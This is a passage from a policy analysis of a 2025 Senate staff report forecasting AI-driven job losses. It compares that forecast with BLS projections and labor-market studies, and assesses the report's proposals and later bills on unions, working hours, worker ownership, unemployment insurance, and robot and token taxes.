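In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. ITIF said they had "wrongly predicted the loss of 47 percent of jobs" and that the Senate staff had repeated their mistake. As evidence, it noted that employment of insurance underwriters, whom Frey and Osborne put at very high risk, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, whom they considered the safest, fell by 8.9%.

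Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many would disappear, and two occupations out of about 700 are too few to judge whether they were right overall. The comparison is still a fair warning against reading such estimates as forecasts of lost jobs, as many people did with their 47% figure and the staff did with a similar kind of estimate.

Rinehart uses the precedent more convincingly. He pointed out that a small change of method had cut the estimate from 47% to 9%. (He credits the 9% to the consultancy PwC, but it comes from a 2016 OECD study by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, which allowed for people in the same occupation doing different tasks.) The occupations at risk also change with the technology. Eloundou and colleagues found that their scores were negatively correlated with Frey and Osborne's once they controlled for other measures, because language models do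 little physical work.

ITIF also described the Senate method incorrectly. It said the staff had used an O*NET ranking of task complexity and assumed that simpler tasks were easier to automate. The staff had GPT-4.1 rate the tasks and used no such ranking.

### An objection from the left

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks Sanders believed the AI industry's advertising. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he argued that language models produce plausible text without regard to truth, that their errors cannot be fixed, and that AI has not measurably raised productivity. He cited a 2025 study in which AI tools made programmers 19% slower. He thinks the danger to jobs is a crash in AI investment.

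His account of what AI can do is out of date. The programming study tested tools from early 2025. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes converting about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), an Engineer's Codex article, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Both projects needed code that runs, so plausible text would not have been enough.

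These showcase projects don't prove that productivity has risen across the economy. Scherer's other points are stronger. Companies do sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and a crash could eliminate many jobs whether or not AI works. In both cases, people would lose their jobs without machines taking over the work.

### Official projections

In contrast to the Senate estimate, BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, forecasts that the economy will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 3.5%. The Senate staff counted gross losses, while BLS projects the net change. The table compares their figures for five occupations. The rows for accountants and truck drivers use BLS's previous projections, for 2024 to 2034.

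| Occupation | Senate staff: jobs replaced in ten years | BLS: change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 40% | +5.6% |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | +5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | About +4% |
| Software developers | 54% | +10% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | −6% |

The nursing figure comes from WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook*, which republishes BLS data. BLS expects AI to take over routine accounting work such as data entry without reducing overall demand for accountants, according to its *Accountants and Auditors*. The staff and BLS differ most on home health and personal care aides. The staff estimate job losses of 40% for home health aides and 25% for personal care aides, while BLS expects the two occupations together to add 847,300 jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026).

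BLS agrees with the staff that clerical work will shrink. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group, partly because of AI. It has also lowered its projected job growth for software developers, quality assurance analysts, and testers. ACTE's *BLS Releases 2024-34 Employment Projections* (2025) listed a gain of 287,900 jobs for the group. A year later, BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* listed a gain of 185,400.

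These projections are weaker evidence against the Senate estimate than they look. BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, whereas the staff think AI will not behave like earlier technologies. BLS warns that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results." It also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projected total could not show mass unemployment, whatever AI's effect.

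### Employment since ChatGPT

If the job losses the staff forecast were spread evenly over ten years, nearly 10 million jobs would disappear each year. BLS counted 170.3 million jobs in 2025, about 2 million more than in 2023, the staff's base year. The losses could still come late in the decade, but they have not started on anything like that scale.

Some occupations are already shrinking. Employment of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, according to BLS data reported by the Daily Herald. Ten years at that pace would eliminate about 39% of these jobs, less than half the 83% that the staff report forecasts.

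*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), the broadest recent study, is by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board. It combined government labor surveys with measures of AI exposure and employers' adoption of AI. Workers in jobs with high exposure and adoption still had lower unemployment than workers in jobs with little of either, but their unemployment had risen more since language models arrived. This was because hiring had weakened, so unemployed people in this group were finding jobs more slowly. The group's rate of job loss had changed little compared with other groups.

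Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that the natural rate of unemployment (the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in recession) had risen by about 0.2 percentage points by mid-2026. In a labor force of about 170 million, that is roughly 340,000 people. They also found that workers in exposed jobs had become more likely to switch activities within the same job, which supports Pethokoukis. Hiring in AI-intensive jobs, they found, had recently begun to recover.

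A slowdown in hiring hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job. Stanford researchers studied records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between late 2022 and September 2025, R&D World reported. Employment of developers over 30 rose by 6% to 9%. Ahn and Carollo cite other studies that found losses among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, but they also cite two, from the Budget Lab at Yale and the Economic Innovation Group, that found no link between AI exposure and recent changes in employment.

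AI may not have caused the young developers' trouble. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Interest rates started to climb that spring, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The gap between younger and older developers seems to be evidence of AI's effect, but employers also often cut entry-level hiring first in an ordinary slump. Rising rates become a less convincing explanation the longer the weakness lasts, and I don't expect one cause to account for all of it.

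Studies based on actual AI use have a further weakness, which is that AI users don't represent the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) point out that computer and mathematical workers account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of US employment. When they reweighted the usage data to match the workforce, the estimated effect on employment shrank by 93% with Claude's data and became indistinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft Copilot, it shrank by 42% but remained statistically significant.

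### Other forecasts

The staff supported their estimate with numbers from McKinsey and Goldman Sachs that measure different things. McKinsey's 60% to 70% is the share of employees' working time, not jobs, spent on activities that technology could automate. McKinsey did not expect companies to automate all of that work within ten years.

The staff wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation." Goldman wrote that AI could "expose the equivalent of" that many jobs to automation, so the staff reported exposed jobs as lost jobs. ITIF accepted the staff's version and argued only that 300 million was less than 10% of the world's jobs. Pethokoukis came closer to Goldman's meaning when he cited its estimate that AI might automate about a quarter of the tasks in rich economies.

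The staff also cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 40% of employers planned to cut staff because of AI. They left out the main forecast in the same *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, that the world would gain 170 million jobs by 2030 and lose 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. That forecast covers many causes besides AI and relies heavily on what employers expect, so it doesn't establish how many jobs AI will eliminate either.

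The report's most alarming quotation comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. That period has more than three years left, but a 0.2-point increase in the natural rate of unemployment is far too small to reach his range.

Outside experts expect slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. Both dates are more than a decade after the staff's deadline. But AI could displace millions of people long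 before it reaches that level, since an employer only needs it to be good enough and cheaper than a worker.

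## What does the report recommend, and what has become of it?

The report makes about 20 recommendations. Most would give workers more power, pay or time off whether or not AI takes their jobs, and only a few deal with automation directly. By early December 2026 none of its main proposals had become law, though members of Congress had introduced bills on several of them and Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections.

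### Unions and working hours

The staff consider worker power the only way to make sure AI benefits workers, so many of their proposals concern unions. They cite contracts unions have already won. For example, dockworkers on both coasts have some protection against being replaced by machines, and video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, have an agreement that AI should support their work without harming them.

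To make such contracts more common, the staff want to more than double union membership from 9% of workers. Doubling it would still leave more than four in five workers outside a union. They want Congress to pass the PRO Act, a long-standing bill that would strengthen the right to organize and penalize employers who violate it. They also propose card check, which would require an employer to recognize a union without an election once a majority of workers have signed cards. Congress would also repeal the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricts strikes and lets states ban contracts that make every worker pay union fees.

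For everyone else, the staff propose national minimum standards, including a minimum wage of at least $17 an hour (it has been $7.25 since 2009), 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, seven paid sick days, and a pension like the one members of Congress get. The standard most closely connected to AI is a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which is meant to give workers some of the productivity gains as free time.

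Sanders and Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, reintroduced a bill for the shorter week in September 2026. It would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years, according to Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*. Employers could still schedule longer weeks if they paid overtime, but they could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. The bill covers only workers who already qualify for overtime, whereas the staff wanted to extend overtime to everyone.

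Moving to a 32-hour week in four years without cutting pay is ambitious. Someone who earns $1,000 for 40 hours makes $25 an hour, and the same pay for 32 hours is $31.25 an hour, or 25% more. Productivity would have to rise by 25% to keep labor costs per unit of output the same, which is about 5.7% a year for four years. At 2% a year, closer to the usual American rate, it would take about 11 years, and workers would get no other raise in the meantime. Shorter hours may make people somewhat more productive, but probably not by enough to close that gap. According to Sataua, Schor estimated in 2026 that AI could let 35 million workers, or 28% of the workforce, move to 32 hours within a decade.

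### Who would own the gains?

The report proposes requiring large companies to transfer at least 20% of their stock to funds for their workers within ten years, and to let workers elect at least 45% of the board. A separate program would lend at least $10 billion to workers who want to buy the businesses they work for. The staff would also ban stock buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, raising the value of the rest.

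The stock proposal would help some workers far more than others. The table uses the 2024 profits the staff listed and each company's approximate worldwide headcount around the end of that year. The last column shows the most an average employee could receive in one year from a 20% stake if the company paid out all its profit.

| Company | Profit | Employees | 20% of profit, per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
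| Walmart | $19.4 billion | 2.1 million | $1,800 |
| UPS | $5.8 billion | 490,000 | $2,400 |
| Amazon | $59.2 billion | 1.56 million | $7,600 |
| JPMorgan Chase | $58.5 billion | 317,000 | $37,000 |
| Meta | $62.4 billion | 74,000 | $169,000 |

A Meta engineer would do very well, but a Walmart cashier would get much less. The staff expect cashiers and other retail workers to be among the groups that lose the most jobs, and a cashier who is laid off might get nothing more. As a partial remedy, the staff propose that companies pay "substantial severance" in stock to anyone they lay off because of AI, but they don't say how much.

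Sanders proposed broader ownership in June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would then own half of each company and use the income to pay dividends to taxpayers and fund education, health care and housing, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The benefits would reach people who have never worked for an AI company. Sanders has spoken of paying Americans $1,000 a year, which would cost about $340 billion annually if everyone received it, nearly six times Amazon's 2024 profit. The bill had no co-sponsors in late September.

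### Benefits and layoff notices

The staff recommend expanding unemployment insurance but give no benefit level or cost. Two Democratic senators have since proposed figures. Mark Kelly of Arizona wants benefits to replace at least 75% of a worker's wages for 26 weeks. Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. The bill would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumps, as CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

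These changes would help people who lose a job but do little for graduates who can't find a first one, because unemployment insurance normally requires a work history. That is a serious gap, since the weakness Ahn and Carollo found in jobs exposed to AI came mainly from slower hiring.

The staff would also update the WARN Act, which requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The revised law would cover smaller layoffs and require companies to report when automation was the cause. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed something similar a month after the staff report. Under their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, large companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, and how many jobs they had left unfilled, because of AI. Counting unfilled jobs improves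 on the staff's version because it could reveal a hiring slowdown.

Other bills on the subject also have bipartisan support. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, which would improve federal tracking of AI layoffs and study rapid retraining. Republicans seem much more willing to measure job losses from AI than to tax AI companies for them.

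Companies would still have to judge the cause of their own layoffs, and Amazon's executives have given different explanations for the same job cuts. New York added a checkbox for automation to its state layoff notices in March 2025, and for months no employer ticked it.

### Which proposals need the forecast?

Sanders had backed many of these ideas for years. The 20% and 45% figures come from his 2020 presidential campaign. He raised the idea of a robot tax in a 2023 book, then introduced a Senate bill for the 32-hour week in 2024 and a pensions bill earlier in 2025. People can support or oppose most of the recommendations without believing that 97 million jobs will disappear.

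Wider unemployment insurance, severance in stock and the robot tax have more to do with job losses. Unemployment insurance and severance pay out only when people lose their jobs, so they would cost relatively little if the forecast were far too high. The robot tax is riskier because companies would pay it from the start, even if the machines displaced few people. Layoff reports are most useful while nobody knows how many jobs AI is eliminating.

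### The robot tax

The staff describe two different taxes. The summary calls for a robot tax "on large corporations," but the full recommendations call for "a direct excise tax on these technologies," meaning AI and automation. An excise is a tax on a particular product, like the federal gasoline tax. A tax on large corporations might charge a hospital chain with few robots while sparing a small warehouse full of them. An excise would charge both for what they bought or used. The staff don't choose between the two, set a rate or define a robot, but they say the money should go to workers harmed by AI.

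Their best evidence is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. It estimates that taxes in the 2010s took at least a quarter of the value of labor but only about 10% of the return on equipment and software, a share that fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. With a gap that large, a company can save money by automating a job even if the machine is no cheaper than the worker before tax.

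ITIF's objection about first-year deductions is only partly true, since companies could deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately, as they do wages, from late 2017 through 2022. The 2025 tax law restored that treatment, so ITIF's argument no longer applies to most new machines. It also leaves out the taxes that fall only on labor. On a $60,000 salary, the employer and employee together owe $9,180 in payroll tax, and the employee owes income tax as well. A company owes no payroll tax on a robot. (Workers do get Social Security and Medicare in return, so the real gap is smaller than the tax rates suggest.)

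Rinehart argued that a robot tax would be redundant because corporate income, capital gains and property taxes already apply to automation. The owners of a very profitable AI system do pay tax on their profits, but a tax on profits need not discourage a company from replacing a worker. Suppose a company pays $100,000 for a machine that brings in $110,000 a year later, a return of 10%. If the company can deduct the whole price immediately, a 21% corporate tax rate saves it $21,000, so the machine effectively costs $79,000. After tax, the company keeps $86,900 of the $110,000, which is still a 10% return on the $79,000.

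Rinehart was more convincing about definitions. Factories use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers, on production lines where people still run the machines and check quality. A tax on the controllers would raise the cost of those workers' equipment too. He also said a failed California bill on automated decisions was written so broadly that it would have covered Excel spreadsheets. A robot tax that applies only to machines that replace people would be very hard to write, because the same machine may replace workers in one company and help them in another.

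ITIF also warned that taxing automation would reduce wage growth and might send manufacturing to China. The risk of relocation is real for factories, since foreign companies would not pay an American excise on their own robots and could still sell their goods in the United States. It is much smaller for fast food restaurants, which can't serve their American customers from abroad.

The staff's other tax proposal, ending the fast write-offs for equipment, avoids the problem of definitions. They estimate it would raise $1.5 trillion over ten years, which they would put toward programs for displaced workers. The estimate is out of date because it comes from a 2020 analysis of Sanders's campaign tax plans. The write-offs also cover delivery vans and farm tractors, and ending them would make investment in general more expensive, including investment in tools that make workers more productive.

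Acemoglu and his coauthors mostly favored lower taxes on labor and higher taxes on capital. In their model, a separate automation tax is useful only if Congress can't set those two taxes at the right levels. Their work therefore supports ending the write-offs, and especially cutting payroll taxes, more than it supports a robot tax. The staff did not recommend a payroll tax cut.

### Taxes on tokens and profits

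Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has since proposed a tax that is easier to define. He and two House colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 7 August 2026. It would tax large AI companies either on their revenue from AI or on the tokens they sell, which are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. The rates would start at 2% of the tokens' value or 3% of revenue, whichever raised more, and increase as unemployment rose above 5%, Osmonbekov reports. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

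A token tax avoids much of the difficulty of defining a robot, because companies already count tokens to bill for them. But it would tax an AI system that helps a nurse write notes at the same rate as one that replaces a clerk, and it would not apply to a warehouse machine unless the machine used a taxed AI service. Models that anyone can download are harder to tax. A company using one would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The government would then have to work out why a company had adopted the model.

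Casar's office expected the tax to save jobs by offsetting some of the tax advantage of automation, but the effect would be small at the starting rates. If a company paid $20,000 a year for an AI service that did $80,000 worth of an employee's work, a 3% tax would add at most $600. The tax makes more sense as a way to raise money for public jobs. Because the rate depends on unemployment, Congress would not have to choose a forecast in advance.

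Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would create taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and AI companies' "excess profits" to pay for higher unemployment benefits and for training in jobs that depend on human judgment and relationships. The fund for these programs would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time. The bill had no co-sponsors the day after its introduction, and Kelly's office had not said how much the taxes would raise, Roll Call reported.

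There is little evidence that the staff report led to these bills. Casar's office cited Dario Amodei's warning about unemployment when it announced his bill, and Kelly had published his plan in fall 2025, at about the same time as the staff report. Bill Gates, who had called for a robot tax long before the report, did so again in August 2026. The connection is much clearer for Sanders's own bills. Osmonbekov presents Sanders's wealth fund as a response to the senator's warning that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs.

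### From sharing the gains to slowing AI down

The staff report did not call for a pause in AI development, but in December 2025, two months after its release, Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers. On 23 September 2026, he and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

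The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and require companies to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, mainly because they feared losing control of AI, whereas the staff were worried about who profits from it.

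Sanders continued to connect the two on 2 December 2026, when he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and warned of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs." Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare such an emergency. The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January. If it passed, it could reduce the value of the AI companies that his wealth fund would half own.

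### The HELP Committee in 2027

Sanders will probably chair the committee again when the new Congress begins in January. Cassidy will no longer lead its Republicans, and in October it was unclear who would (Lim, 2026, *Republican leadership of Senate health panel in doubt*). *Sanders: ‘Medicare for All’ will be HELP priority* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky has since announced that he plans to take the position, and gives the new Senate majority as 56 to 44.

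Sanders promised a "hard look at the impact of AI and robotics," according to *US Sen. Bernie Sanders vows to revive 'Medicare for All' debate* (News From The States, 2026), but as that headline suggests, AI is not first on his list. *Santa Sanders* (Gurley, 2026) reports that he also wants a vote on the PRO Act and a $20 minimum wage, $3 more than the staff recommended.

As chair, he could move the labor proposals, including the 32-hour week, through his committee, but the robot tax and unemployment insurance fall mainly under the Finance Committee. Any bill that has not passed by January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Budget bills need only a simple majority, which could help a robot tax but probably not the PRO Act. Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto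 takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Hearings are easier to arrange. Sanders asked Cassidy in March 2026 to hold one with Bezos, and from the following January Sanders could schedule it himself. If Bezos declined, the committee could subpoena him by majority vote under its current rules, which Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* describes.
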